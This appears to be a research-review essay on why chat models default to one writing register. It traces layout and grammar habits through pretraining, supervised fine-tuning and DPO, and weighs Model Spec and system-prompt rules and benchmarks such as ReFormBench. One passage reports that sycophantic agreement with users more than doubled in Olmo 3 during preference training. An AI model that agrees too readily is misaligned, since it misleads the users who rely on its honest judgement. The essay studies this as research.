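Freeburg also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. On ten essay topics, the base model produced 28 layout features in 8,186 words (3.4 per 1,000), and the tuned version produced 5 in 9,241 words (0.5 per 1,000).

The result doesn't fit well with any theory in which post-training creates the habit of heavy layout, because here post-training removed most of the layout. It also shows that a model can pick up Markdown from pretraining alone. But it comes from only one small model, ten essays and a single author. Each bullet point counts separately, so one long list could account for most of the 28. The figure for the tuned version is also unstable, because the same model used 1.9 layout features per 1,000 words in the twelve-model test, more than three times as many as here. A base model only continues text, so it may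 follow an essay title with whatever tends to come next on a web page, such as a list of other essay titles, which the count would include.

Llama 3.1 8B may also be an exception. Mahapatra compared four base models with their tuned versions on 24 features of layout, punctuation and wording, expressing each feature's rate as a multiple of its rate in training text. After tuning, the average multiple fell by 14 percent in Llama 3.1 8B but rose by 138 percent in Mistral 7B, 174 percent in Llama 3.2 3B and 1,194 percent in OLMo 1B.

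Mahapatra concludes that post-training doesn't cause the style, because none of the four changes was statistically significant. That doesn't follow, because the test averages multiples that range from zero to about 2,000 and so could hardly have detected a real change. For the tuned OLMo model, headings alone account for more than four-fifths of the average. That model used headings about 2,100 times as often as Dolma does, but this is still less than one heading per 1,000 tokens. All 15 prompts asked for explanatory essays, so the comparison also can't show whether either kind of model changes its layout for a letter.

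The two sources may not be entirely separate. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used "delve into", a phrase typical of chat models, about 178 times as often as it appears in The Pile. Part of the difference must come from the essay topics. But Llama 3.1's training text runs to December 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT, so the base model may also have learned the phrase from web pages that chat models wrote.

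### How example answers fix a style

Supervised fine-tuning copies habits at roughly the rate at which they occur. Suppose that a share $q$ of the example answers to some kind of request contain a list, and that the model writes a list with probability $p$. Training tries to minimise

$$L(p) = -q \ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = q$. If 60 percent of the examples have lists, about 60 percent of the model's answers will too. Unlike preference training, this stage does not amplify a tendency. If it makes a model's style uniform, the examples must have been uniform, or must have included so few letters and messages that the model fell back on what it learned from other requests.

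*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi et al., 2026) demonstrated this copying in Tülu 3, a chat model that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1 and released with all its training data. Tülu 3 tends to end its solutions to two-part maths problems with "I hope it is correct", a phrase that appears in 93 percent of the answers to such problems in its training data. The researchers trained new models on different mixtures of answers with and without the phrase. How often the models used it depended on the mixture, and they never used it when it was absent from the examples, so the habit did not come from pretraining.

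Language models write uniform examples, so such examples are easy to obtain. In *SCAR*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2024) compared human answers with two sets from older chat models such as GPT-3.5. In one set the model rewrote the human answer, keeping its content, and in the other it answered from scratch. The models' answers were more alike in sentence structure, punctuation and layout than the human answers. On programming questions, the models' answers differed from one another in variety of vocabulary only a third as much as the human answers did. On general questions, the gap between human and GPT-3.5 answers was smaller, at 10 to 22 percent.

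The paper also shows why developers might want uniform examples. A code model fine-tuned on human answers solved 26.6 percent of programming problems at the first attempt. This rose to 29.8 percent with GPT-3.5's rewrites of those answers and 31.0 percent with GPT-3.5's own answers, although a grading model rated all three sets about equally helpful. With the same three kinds of data, a general model's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 1.9 to 3.6 to 5.7 percent. A language model judged those comparisons, and its verdicts may just reflect style, but the programming results came from running the code. Because the tests covered only programming and general questions, and not tasks such as writing a letter, a developer who relied on them would make the examples more uniform and see only gains.

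Copying could also help explain why competing models write alike. If a teacher model's average in each register is $a + b\,h_r$, a student that imitates it perfectly will have the same $a$ and $b$. The student will therefore have the same compressed range, even if nobody who built it preferred that. The developers of Olmo 3 took example answers from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 for one version, and from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, among other sources, for another. The leading companies publish much less about their examples, so it is unclear how far this applies to their models.

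Example answers can also teach a model to change register in response to the wording of a request rather than the situation. Developers assemble these examples from separate collections, each meant to teach one skill, and Murray and colleagues found that Tülu 3 had learned accidental features of these collections. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its data, 85 percent of them in a single programming collection, and the model sometimes writes code in reply to formally worded questions that don't call for any. Another set of examples pairs simple questions with short stories. In one, a parent who wants to encourage a child to read receives a tale titled "Alex's Literary Adventure". Tülu 3 gives literary replies to some plain questions about 8 percent of the time.

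### Which stage adds what

Accidental habits like these usually survive the later stages of training, which for Tülu 3 were DPO and then reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. In the cases that Murray and colleagues followed, these stages sometimes strengthened a habit and sometimes weakened it, but did not generally remove it. The researchers found no way to predict which would happen.

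Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed a broader kind of uniformity through two versions of Olmo 3. They sampled 16 answers to each request in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The changes below are percentages of the base model's diversity:

| Version | Fine-tuning on examples | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
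|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (examples from two models) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct (examples from many sources) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

The Think and Instruct versions went through the same three training stages but lost most of their diversity at different ones. Think's narrow fine-tuning examples left little diversity for DPO to remove, while Instruct's broader examples left more. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model, so its more varied examples restored some of the diversity that Think had lost. The stage that removes the most diversity therefore depends on the data as well as the method, and a result from one model may not hold for another.

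These figures concern the meaning of several answers to one request, not their style across registers. The variety of words and phrases stayed level or rose.

Kou and colleagues measured something closer to register, namely how far replies followed the user's British spelling, on their scale from 0 to 1. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 0.171 as a base model, 0.120 after fine-tuning on examples, 0.058 after DPO and 0.060 after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning thus accounts for a little under half of the fall and DPO for the rest. The fall for informal English is harder to divide between stages because the base model's score is uncertain. It was 0.413 when the researchers put the request in a chat format, but only 0.023 in another of the paper's comparisons. The score after DPO was 0.009, so post-training cut the model's response to informal English by a factor of about 46 or about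 2.6, depending on the base score.

Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, ran AI-writing detectors on base and tuned models' continuations of the same human-written openings, in five kinds of text including news, fiction and student essays. Pangram, one of the most accurate detectors, flagged 98.5 percent of the tuned models' texts and 9.2 percent of the base models'. Part of the gap came from the chat format used to prompt the tuned models, but when three pairs of models were given identical prompts, the tuned versions' rates were still 31 to 90 percentage points higher. For OLMo and Tülu models, the effect was strongest at supervised fine-tuning, and later stages added to it in some kinds of text. Because detectors respond to anything that distinguishes AI writing, these results can't separate the effects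 of grammar from those of punctuation or layout.

Even a change that appears at the preference stage may be copied from another model. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how the developers of Olmo 3 made 125,000 of its preference pairs by taking the chosen answer from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B, which is about fifty times smaller. The developers assumed that the larger model's answer would be better, so nobody compared the two. If the larger model also uses more headings or heavier noun phrases, DPO will reinforce them, even though no reader or reward model favoured them. The paper reports that a different habit, agreeing with users too readily, more than doubled in Olmo 3 at this stage, and that these pairs contributed more to the increase than pairs judged by a GPT model.

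Layout and grammar may well have different origins, and so may different kinds of layout. The fine-tuned Llama 3 model that Zhang and colleagues started with already used lists often but hardly ever used bold text, so in that case lists came largely from the earlier stages and bold text from preference training. For grammar, the fact that the Llama 3 base models used grammatical features at near-human rates suggests that the habit came from post-training, but comparing only the first and last versions can't show which part of post-training caused it.

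### An experiment that could separate the stages

Researchers could settle the question by taking one openly documented model, such as Olmo 3 or Tülu 3, and giving the version from each training stage the same requests for letters, messages, recipes, reports and conversation. They would then calculate the slope $b$ at each stage, once for layout and once for grammar. If web text were responsible, $b$ would already be low in the base model. If example answers were responsible, it would fall at supervised fine-tuning. A fall at DPO would point to the preference data, and they would then need to find out whether those pairs recorded anyone's judgement or only the difference between two models.

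None of the studies described here does all of this. The main obstacle is testing the base model. Nieth and colleagues left out base models because these tend not to follow requests, so they tested only the finished version of Apertus 70B, which is openly documented. Kou and colleagues' two figures for the same base model show how much the format of the request can matter. Researchers could test every version in two ways, by having it continue the opening of a human letter or recipe, and by giving it a few requests with plain human replies before the real one. If the two methods gave different results for the base model, its score would be too uncertain to compare with those of later versions.

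Two easier tests need no base model. Fine-tuning teaches a model to use lists about as often as its example answers do, so researchers could count the lists in those answers for each kind of request and check whether letters and reports differ. They could also repeat the experiment with "I hope it is correct", replacing only the example letters and messages with plain human ones. If the retrained model wrote plain letters, and still did so after DPO, the example answers would be the main cause. If the headings returned after DPO, better examples would not be enough to prevent them.

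## The view that models can vary their style but are not asked to

The fourth view is that chat models can still write in many registers but default to one style when nobody specifies another. If so, a short instruction should be enough to get the right style without retraining, and it matters less where the model's habits came from. This is mostly true for layout but looks doubtful for grammar. GPT-4o used participial clauses at about five times the human rate even when Reinhart and colleagues gave it 500 words to imitate and asked for the same style.

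### Why a company would want a default

People use the same assistant for homework, legal research, shopping and grief. They may read its reply in the chat window or paste it into an email, a slide or a text message, and the model usually can't tell which. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives this as one reason for writing specific rules, noting that a model "rarely knows the user's full situation, intent, downstream use".

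A cautious writer in this position would choose a style that few readers could object to. OpenAI (2025) described one in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. By default, the model should sound "like a colleague, rather than a close personal friend", and be polite enough that the user could show the reply to a coworker, teacher or doctor. This explains a neutral, slightly formal tone well. A condolence note in that tone would be stiff, but it probably wouldn't hurt Tom.

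Caution is a worse explanation of heavy formatting, because a company that only wanted to avoid serious mistakes would make plain paragraphs the default. Suppose that 90 percent of the requests whose setting a model can't identify would suit a list, and the rest are for personal messages. Suppose also that prose causes the reader 1 unit of annoyance where a list would have been better, and a list causes 20 units in a personal message. Always using a list then causes $0.1 \times 20 = 2$ units on average, while always using prose causes $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. Prose is also easier to paste, because many email programs and messaging apps show the double asterisks that a chat window turns into bold text.

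### Defaults that context can override

The October 2025 Spec ranks instructions by authority, from root rules, which neither users nor developers can override, down to what OpenAI calls guidelines, which include most of the advice on style. A user has to ask explicitly to change a default one level above guidelines, such as objectivity. The model can also override a guideline based on hints, including "contextual cues, background knowledge, or user history". For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing. If a user opens with "yooooooooo", the right reply is "Yo! What's up?", and OpenAI marks "Hello! How can I assist you today?" as too formal.

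One guideline is to reply in Markdown unless someone specifies otherwise. Another is that formatting "should be used judiciously to aid the user in scanning the response". The examples are more sensitive to register than these general guidelines. When a user writes that their father died last year and their friends seem tired of hearing about it, the recommended reply is three paragraphs with no headings or lists. For a spoken conversation about planning a party, OpenAI marks a long bulleted answer as a mistake because it overloads the user with detail.

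Under these rules, asking for a condolence note is already an instruction about style. The colleague hasn't mentioned headings, but the occasion is a contextual cue that should override the default just as "yooooooooo" does. So by OpenAI's own standard, a model can't be excused for using headings because nobody asked for a plain note.

It is unclear how often OpenAI's models meet this standard. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI models with 596 short conversations and had GPT-5 Thinking grade the replies. Compliance with the Spec as a whole rose from 72 percent for GPT-4o to 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking, and was 87 percent for GPT-5.4 Thinking. But the test covers many topics, from dangerous requests to honesty, with an average of fewer than three conversations for each of 225 points. A model could therefore do well overall while often choosing the wrong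 register.

OpenAI has since changed its approach. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier version, described the style section as default guidance on formatting and delivery, and gave "neat bullet points" as an example. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI published a version organised around five core values, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. This version drops most of the detailed style guidance, as Newsroom America reported in *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), and style should now adapt to what people prefer. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) also reports the cut, citing the spec's changelog. A new subsection explains how the model should use earlier conversations, memories and other context.

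Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions of the spec and found that guidelines remain weak defaults that context can override. The new version adds several pages on using context, which tell the model to adjust to a user's history without overgeneralising from it. He also quotes a passage in which OpenAI criticises a model that "follows instructions only literally". The new version therefore relies less on a written default and more on the model's judgement about what each person wants.

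But a model can adapt to a person's preferences without adapting to the situation. If the colleague likes bullet points and the model remembers this, it may use them in everything it writes for her, including the note for Tom. In the earlier equation, each user would get a different constant $a$, while the slope $b$ could stay as low as before.

### Formatting rules in Anthropic's system prompts

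Anthropic gives Claude the opposite default, at least in its own apps. Anthropic's *System Prompts* reproduces the prompts for the company's website and mobile apps. These prompts don't apply to the API, which other companies use to build products on Claude.

The April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 contains several overlapping rules on layout. Claude should use the minimum formatting that makes a reply clear, and answer casual messages and simple questions in sentences. It should write reports, documents and explanations in prose, without lists, unless the person asks for a list or a ranking. A more general rule allows lists where complicated content would be unclear without them. Some other rules depend on how the user writes. For example, Claude may use an emoji if the user's last message contained one.

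Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compared the prompts of two later models, taking the newer text from a public collection of leaked prompts. The main rules changed as follows:

| Situation | Opus 4.7 and Fable 5.0 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports and explanations | prose, unless the person asks for a list | no separate rule |
| Complicated content | lists only if essential for clarity | lists if they help with clarity |
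| Conversation | prose, unless the person asks for a list | no formatting if friendly, personal or emotional |
| Refusing a request | no bullet points | no bullet points |

The older rules discourage lists almost everywhere. A model that followed them perfectly would write both letters and reports in plain paragraphs, although people often put headings and lists in reports. Its layout would suit Tom's note but would still be insensitive to register, because it would hardly change with the situation. The Fable 5.1 rules allow more formatting in general and forbid it where it would seem cold, which is closer to what people do. Their stated reason is that formatting "lends a more formal and professional tone to the conversation".

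Even the newer rule may not help the colleague, because it describes the chat and not the text the user wants to send. Her request could be businesslike even though the note is personal. To get the layout right, Claude would have to apply the reason behind the rule to a text meant for somebody else.

In the essays that Freeburg collected, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 used layout at almost the same rate when given no instruction about it. If the companies' written defaults caused the uniform style, we would expect OpenAI's models to format heavily and Claude to write plainly. The shared habit therefore probably came from training.

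### What a rule reveals about a model

Each of these rules could be evidence of a fault, since a company pays to process the system prompt in every conversation and would have little reason to forbid something its model never does. Breunig calls some of these rules "hot fixes", quick repairs for problems that training didn't remove. The clearest example in Fable 5.1's prompt is a new instruction to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Breunig suggests that the overuse of "honestly" was either hard to train out or reported too late.

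The inference is reasonable for a rule that specific and recent, but weaker for the rules on lists. Anthropic may keep a rule from an earlier model because nobody has checked whether the new one needs it. Freeburg's essays from Claude Opus 4.6 contained only about one layout feature per 1,000 words without any instruction, but the prompt for the next version, Opus 4.7, still had a long passage against lists. A company may also write a rule to prevent a rare but embarrassing failure. With millions of users, a model that used bullet points in one refusal in a thousand would still do so often. Or a rule may reflect a product choice, such as wanting the app to sound conversational.

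A change in a rule is just as ambiguous. Anthropic may have relaxed its rules in Fable 5.1 because the model no longer overused lists, or because the old rules had gone too far. Breunig favours the second reading. He complains that Fable 5 and Opus 5 "write in bulleted lists while actively avoiding bullets", meaning that they pack curt points into dense paragraphs. He blames this partly on a prompt that discouraged bullets without explaining why. This is one reader's impression, but the mechanism is plausible. A model that plans its answer as a list and then removes the bullets will leave out the words that connect one point to the next.

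Researchers could check for the habit directly, because developers can use the same Claude models without Anthropic's prompt. They could send the same requests for letters, reports and recipes with and without the rules, and compare the layout. If the rules made no difference, the habit would already have gone. The fourth view predicts instead that headings would disappear from letters only when the rules were present. That would show that training had left the habit in place but that the model could drop it when told to.

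### Asking for the opposite of the default

An instruction tests a model's formatting habits only if it conflicts with them. A ban on bullet points, for example, proves little if the model was going to write paragraphs anyway. In *ReFormBench*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore started by recording how ten models formatted their answers without instructions. They removed any mention of format from 910 questions, had each model answer them, and described the answers using 66 features of format, such as headings, bulleted lists and closing invitations.

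Next they wrote 5,000 instructions, each adding three formatting requirements to one of the questions. A requirement counts as a correction for a model if it forbids something in that model's free answer or demands something the answer lacked, so a ban on lists can be a correction for one model but not for another.

The benchmark has two scores. The simpler one is the share of replies that meet all three requirements. The other follows corrections across different instructions for the same question. If a ban on lists appears in three of them, the model gets credit only if it obeys all three times. Gao and colleagues apply the same test to pairs and triples of corrections, each of which must succeed wherever it appears. If $R_K$ is the share of sets of $K$ corrections that pass, the correction score is

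$$\frac{R_1 + R_2 + R_3}{3}$$

It ranged from 34.0 percent for an older Qwen model to 64.7 percent for Kimi K3. Here are the results for five of the ten models:

| Model | Replies meeting all three requirements | Single corrections that always held ($R_1$) | Sets of three that always held ($R_3$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 82.8% | 80.2% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.0% | 78.6% | 46.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.4% | 65.8% | 24.7% |
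| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.1% | 63.7% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.8% | 62.0% | 20.6% |

The last column looks worse than it is, because one failure anywhere spoils the whole set. Suppose a model obeys each correction 90 percent of the time, independently, and every correction appears in two instructions. A single correction must then succeed twice, a pair four times and a triple six times:

$$0.9^2 = 0.81, \qquad 0.9^4 \approx 0.66, \qquad 0.9^6 \approx 0.53$$

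Kimi K3's actual figures were 0.80, 0.64 and 0.50. A model that fails half of the hardest tests may therefore still follow about nine in ten corrections.

The benchmark is also deliberately difficult. Gao and colleagues discarded the instructions that models followed most easily, and a requirement may specify how many headings to use and what to call them. An instruction like "Write this as a plain note" is much simpler. In Freeburg's essays, eleven of the twelve models used no layout at all when Markdown was banned.

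A further experiment with one model, Qwen3.6-27B, gives the best estimate of how strongly a default resists instruction. Given one requirement at a time, the model met 86.8 percent of those that went against its free answer and 91.3 percent of those that agreed with it. Conflict with the default added only 4.5 points to the failure rate, and the model often failed on details even when the requirement agreed with its default. This strongly supports the fourth view, at least for layout and for this model, because a deeply fixed habit should have made a much larger difference.

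This result does not extend to grammar, because the benchmark checks the visible form of a reply but not its quality. A model could comply with a ban on lists by running its bullet points together into the kind of paragraph that Breunig dislikes.

### Whether corrections interfere or fade

Qwen3.6-27B did worse when it received the three requirements together. It met all three in 64.4 percent of replies, compared with the 70.5 percent expected from its results on each requirement separately. Success fell from 86.8 to 84.1 percent for requirements that went against its free answer, and from 91.3 to 87.3 percent for those that agreed with it. Asking for several changes at once thus made the model less reliable even at things it tended to do anyway. For example, a user who bans headings in a letter and asks for a particular closing line might get bold text that the model would otherwise have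 left out. The effect is small, and the experiment doesn't show which requirements interfered with which others.

Some of these failures probably come from inattention. Gao and colleagues added a fixed reminder to every instruction for Qwen3.5-9B, a small model. It told the model to identify the requirements, plan the simplest structure that meets them, leave out anything not requested, and check the reply before answering. The share of replies that met all three requirements rose from 52.8 to 65.2 percent, and the correction score rose from 40.3 to 46.1 percent. The model could therefore follow many instructions it had previously neglected.

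ReFormBench tests single replies, so it doesn't measure whether a model still follows a ban on bullet points twenty messages later. If a model followed the ban in 95 percent of replies, and lapses were independent, it would get through twenty replies without a lapse only about 36 percent of the time ($0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$). Lapses may not be independent, though, because a model's earlier replies are part of its input and it tends to continue in the same way. A stray list could make later lists more likely, and a run of plain replies could make them less likely.

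The companies' documents give two reasons to expect some fading. Anthropic says it can add a "long conversation reminder" to a user's message to help Claude remember its instructions, which is weak evidence that Claude sometimes loses track of them. OpenAI says in the October 2025 Spec that ChatGPT shortens very long conversations, giving priority to the newest and most relevant parts, so the model may no longer have access to an earlier request for plain prose.

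Users can avoid repeating themselves by saving a preference. Anthropic offers settings for tone and formatting, and OpenAI has a menu for style, warmth and emojis, according to its *Model Release Notes*. However, a saved preference applies to every request, so "Never use bullet points" would fix Tom's note but spoil a packing list. Similarly, when Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the long ChatGPT system prompt, its grammar shifted by about the same amount in every type of text. A standing instruction mostly changes the offset $a$, not the slope $b$.

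### Who should work out the register

The main objection to the fourth view is that if a saved preference can't produce the right variation, the user has to give a new instruction for each situation. Someone who writes "no headings, no bold labels, short sentences, use contractions" has already worked out what a condolence note should look like, and the model only has to follow the instructions. Most people can't describe grammar like this. The colleague would see that "this difficult period of bereavement" was wrong, but she might not know to ask for fewer abstract nouns. Tests such as ReFormBench measure only whether a model can write in a register on request, which is a different skill from choosing the right one without being told.

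Defenders of the view can reply that the model often lacks the information to infer the register. A request to "explain how vaccines work" could be for a child, a slide or a biology exam, and the best answer would be different for each. A human writer given only those four words would also have to guess.

A little mathematics shows how far this reply could go. Let $h$ be the score on dimension 1 that would suit a request, and let $x$ be everything the model can see. Suppose the model has complete command of every register and wants to make its average squared error as small as possible. Its best choice is the expected value of $h$ given $x$. If the relationship is roughly linear, its average score in register $r$ will be

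$$m_r = (1-b)\,\bar h + b\,h_r, \qquad b = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[h \mid x]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(h)}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average of $h$ over all requests. The slope $b$ is now the share of the variation in suitable styles that the model can predict from what it sees. If requests reveal everything, $b = 1$. If they reveal nothing, $b = 0$ and the model writes everything in the average style.

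Suppose the average request calls for something like academic prose, so $\bar h = -15$, and the visible information predicts a fifth of the variation. Then $b = 0.2$ and $(1-b)\,\bar h = -12$, the same values as for the invented model with the compressed range in the first section. A perfectly skilled writer who had only this information would therefore produce the same scores as that model, so a compressed range does not prove that a model lacks either the ability or the judgement to vary its style.

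The formula assumes that a style halfway between two registers is a sensible compromise, which isn't always true. A text that was half letter and half report would suit neither purpose, so a writer who had to guess might do better to pick the more likely register. The writer would still produce uniform text when most requests looked alike.

Missing information may well explain why so many ordinary questions with little context get the same kind of answer, but it can't explain the many failures that occurred when the model had plenty of information. The colleague told the model that the text was a short condolence note for someone whose father had died. Nieth and colleagues described the speakers and the setting, and the models' conversations were still far from human ones. In the tests by Kou and colleagues, the request itself was in informal English, and models barely responded to it.

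Researchers could measure how much of the compression comes from missing information by sending each request in three versions: alone, with a note about where the text was going ("I'll text this to my sister"), and with a detailed description of the style. If $b$ rose sharply when the destination was added, missing information was mostly responsible for the default style. If it rose only when the style was described, the model could write in the register but did not infer from the destination that it should. If it stayed low in all three, the model might be unable to vary its style. On present evidence, a detailed description would probably work well for layout but much less well for grammar.

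Companies can also supply some of the information. OpenAI already uses a system message to tell its models when a conversation is spoken, and an email program with a built-in assistant could do the same for email. The model could ask where the text is going, but users may find this tiresome. In its prompt for Opus 4.7, Anthropic tells Claude that when minor details are missing, people usually want "a reasonable attempt now, not to be interviewed first".

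## Whether the wrong register shows a failure to understand the user

A colleague who explains that Tom's father has died, and gets back three bullet points with bold labels, may well conclude that the model hasn't understood her. The worry goes beyond style. People leave much of what they want unsaid, and a model that misses an unstated wish about headings might also miss one about what to leave out of a letter. The argument from style to understanding runs as follows:

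1. What a user wants includes requirements of style that she doesn't state.
2. A model that had grasped these requirements would meet them.
3. Chat models often fail to meet them.
4. So, in those cases, the models haven't grasped them.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and there is good evidence that models often fail. All seven models that Nieth and colleagues tested fell outside the human range when they had to work out the style from a description of the situation. It is also hard to deny that the colleague has unstated requirements, but such requirements vary in strength. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a chat model as they liked. Compared with people who wrote without a model, heavy users felt that their essays were less in their own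 voice, but they were about as satisfied with the result. So a wish to sound like oneself can evidently be real without mattering much.

The doubtful premise is that a model that had grasped a requirement would meet it.

### Knowing the fitting style and using it

People don't always write in the style they know is right. A lawyer may know that a note to a bereaved friend should be warm and plain, and still write "in respect of your recent loss" out of habit. But such cases are rare, so a stiff note usually suggests that its writer misjudged the occasion.

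Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that inferring a failure of understanding from a poor answer is much less safe with language models than with people. In people, the abilities that come with understanding mostly go together, so failing at one is evidence against the others. A language model's output comes from many parallel mechanisms of differing quality. Queloz and Beckmann compare the model to a jury whose members change every morning, with each panel leaving notes for the next. The jury delivers a single verdict, but the notes may contain a sound argument that didn't decide it. Similarly, a model may give a poor answer because other signals outweighed sound processing.

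In Tom's case, some mechanisms in the model might detect a bereavement and make a plain note more likely, while others, which preference training has strengthened, make headings more likely for anything with several parts. If the second group has the stronger effect, the note looks the same as one from a model that never detected the bereavement.

The wrong register therefore has at least three possible causes. The model may fail to infer the fitting style from what it knows, it may infer the style without acting on it, or it may lack information that any writer would need. A small extension of the earlier equation shows why the writing alone can't tell them apart. Let $i$ be the share of the variation in fitting styles that requests reveal, $j$ how closely the model's internal estimate follows what they reveal, and $k$ how closely its writing follows that estimate. If all three relationships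 are linear, the slope is their product:

$$b = i \times j \times k$$

A slope of 0.2 could come from requests that reveal little ($i = 0.2$), a model that infers badly ($j = 0.2$), or a model whose habits override what it has inferred ($k = 0.2$), with the other two factors at 1. It could also come from moderate losses at all three steps, since $0.6 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 \approx 0.22$. The previous section's calculation covered only the case where $j = k = 1$, a perfectly skilled writer with too little information.

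If a model infers the right style but doesn't use it, whether it "understands" the user depends partly on what the word means. Queloz and Beckmann propose that an AI understands something only if it has sound internal mechanisms that it reliably applies where they are relevant and that control its output. By this definition, a model whose formatting habit overrides its grasp of the bereavement doesn't fully understand the request, and the doubtful premise becomes true. But we then learn less from the conclusion, because a model can fail to understand the user even when it has inferred the right style. The definition suits the colleague, who only has to decide whether to trust the model with the note, but a developer who wants to repair the model needs to know which step failed.

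### Three tasks for one request

Researchers could separate the three causes by giving a model the colleague's request in three forms:

- **Name:** the model says what tone, length and layout would suit the note.
- **Choose:** the model picks the better of two drafts with the same content, one plain and one with headings and bold labels.
- **Write:** the model writes the note, with no mention of style.

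Each task needs its own conversation, because a model's earlier answer, such as "a few warm, plain sentences", would in effect be an instruction for the next task. People should write both drafts, so that the model can't favour its own phrasing, and the order of the drafts should vary. The choice also needs two versions, one where the drafts differ only in layout and one where they differ only in grammar, since a model might choose correctly in only one of them.

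Two controls matter more than these details. The first is to include requests that call for a list, such as one for packing advice, because a model that always prefers plain text would otherwise pass all three tasks regardless of the request. The score for the choice task is then the share of note requests for which the model chooses the plain draft minus the same share for packing requests, which is zero for any model with a fixed preference. The second control is to give a group of people the same tasks with the same text. If they can't agree on a fitting style, the request doesn't contain enough information to choose one.

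| Names the style | Chooses the plain draft | Writes a plain note | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | The model infers the style and acts on it |
| yes | yes | no | It can infer the style, but something else controls its writing |
| yes | no | no | It can state the convention but not apply it, or a format bias affects its choices too |
| no | yes | no | It recognises a good note on sight but can't work out the style in advance |
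| no | yes | yes | It writes well without being able to explain how, like many people |
| no | no | no | It fails to infer the style if people manage to, and lacks information if they don't |

The pattern "yes, yes, no" has two possible explanations. The model may have inferred the style while writing but still used its habitual one, or it may not have inferred the style until someone asked. It would help to have the model name the style and then write the note in the same conversation. If the headings disappear, the knowledge was available but the model wasn't using it. If they stay, the habit is strong enough to persist after a reminder.

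A wrong answer to the naming question is also weak evidence. Lam, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility*, studied a known difference between how people use pronouns and how they interpret them. Some models showed the same difference, but the result depended on model size and on how the researchers worded the questions about language. A naming task should therefore use several wordings, because failing on only one of them doesn't show that a model lacks the knowledge.

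### Models as judges and as writers

Several studies have compared what models recognise with what they produce, though none uses all three tasks on register. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026) tested up to 14 models on three matters of appropriate or logical language. In one test, models either chose the better of two words to fill a gap, such as "a" or "the" before "sun", or judged whether a completed sentence was appropriate. Qwen-3-14B was 56 percentage points more accurate at judging than at filling the gap. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 filled the gaps perfectly but were 14 and 18 points less accurate at judging.

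Judging an item correctly didn't reliably predict writing it well, either. GPT-4o supplied the right word for 64 percent of the items it had judged correctly and for all of those it had misjudged. So whether a model picks the plain draft for Tom may not show how well it would write its own.

Part of the gap between judging and writing in another of their tasks has a simpler explanation. The task uses questions that contain a false assumption a good answer should reject, such as "How old is the current king of France?" The models had to identify the assumption themselves when writing answers, but were told what it was when judging whether an answer accepted it. The gap therefore partly reflects this difference in information, which the condolence test would avoid by giving the model the same request each time.

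Politeness is closer to register. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) used scenes in which one character asks another about a performance. The model was told how good the performance was, from 0 to 3 hearts, and whether the speaker wanted to be informative, kind or both. In the multiple-choice version, it picked from eight answers, such as "It was terrible" and "It wasn't amazing". GPT-4o's choices had a rank correlation of 0.75 with people's, while the smallest models' choices had almost no correlation with them. When told to be both kind and informative about a bad performance, the best-fitting open model preferred "It wasn't terrible" to "It was bad", as people do.

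When GPT-4o and two other models wrote their own replies, they clearly adapted to the speaker's aim. Readers preferred a model's reply written for the stated aim to one written for a different aim in 75 percent of comparisons, compared with 66 percent for replies written by people. But people hedged less as the performance got better, while the models kept hedging even when giving praise. The models also tended to use "fabulous" and "excellent" where people wrote "awesome" and "great".

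Missing information can't explain this, because the scene stated both the quality of the performance and the speaker's aim. A general failure to infer what the aim called for can't explain it either. The most likely cause is a habit of caution that persists where it isn't needed, so the failure is mostly in how the models respond rather than in how they understand the user. But models sometimes softened bad news when the aim was only to inform, even though the eight fixed answers left little room for hedging, so the habit may also affect which answer they choose. The readers also preferred the models' replies to people's in 66 percent of trials. Readers don't always want the human pattern, which is a problem for any test that uses human writing as its standard.

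Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, came closest to testing the three tasks. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to classify, produce and edit examples. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40 percent of the tasks that asked them to produce an example. They got about 28 percent of the classifications wrong, which the paper reports as a 55 percent failure rate because its scale sets guessing at 100. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then acknowledged that they didn't.

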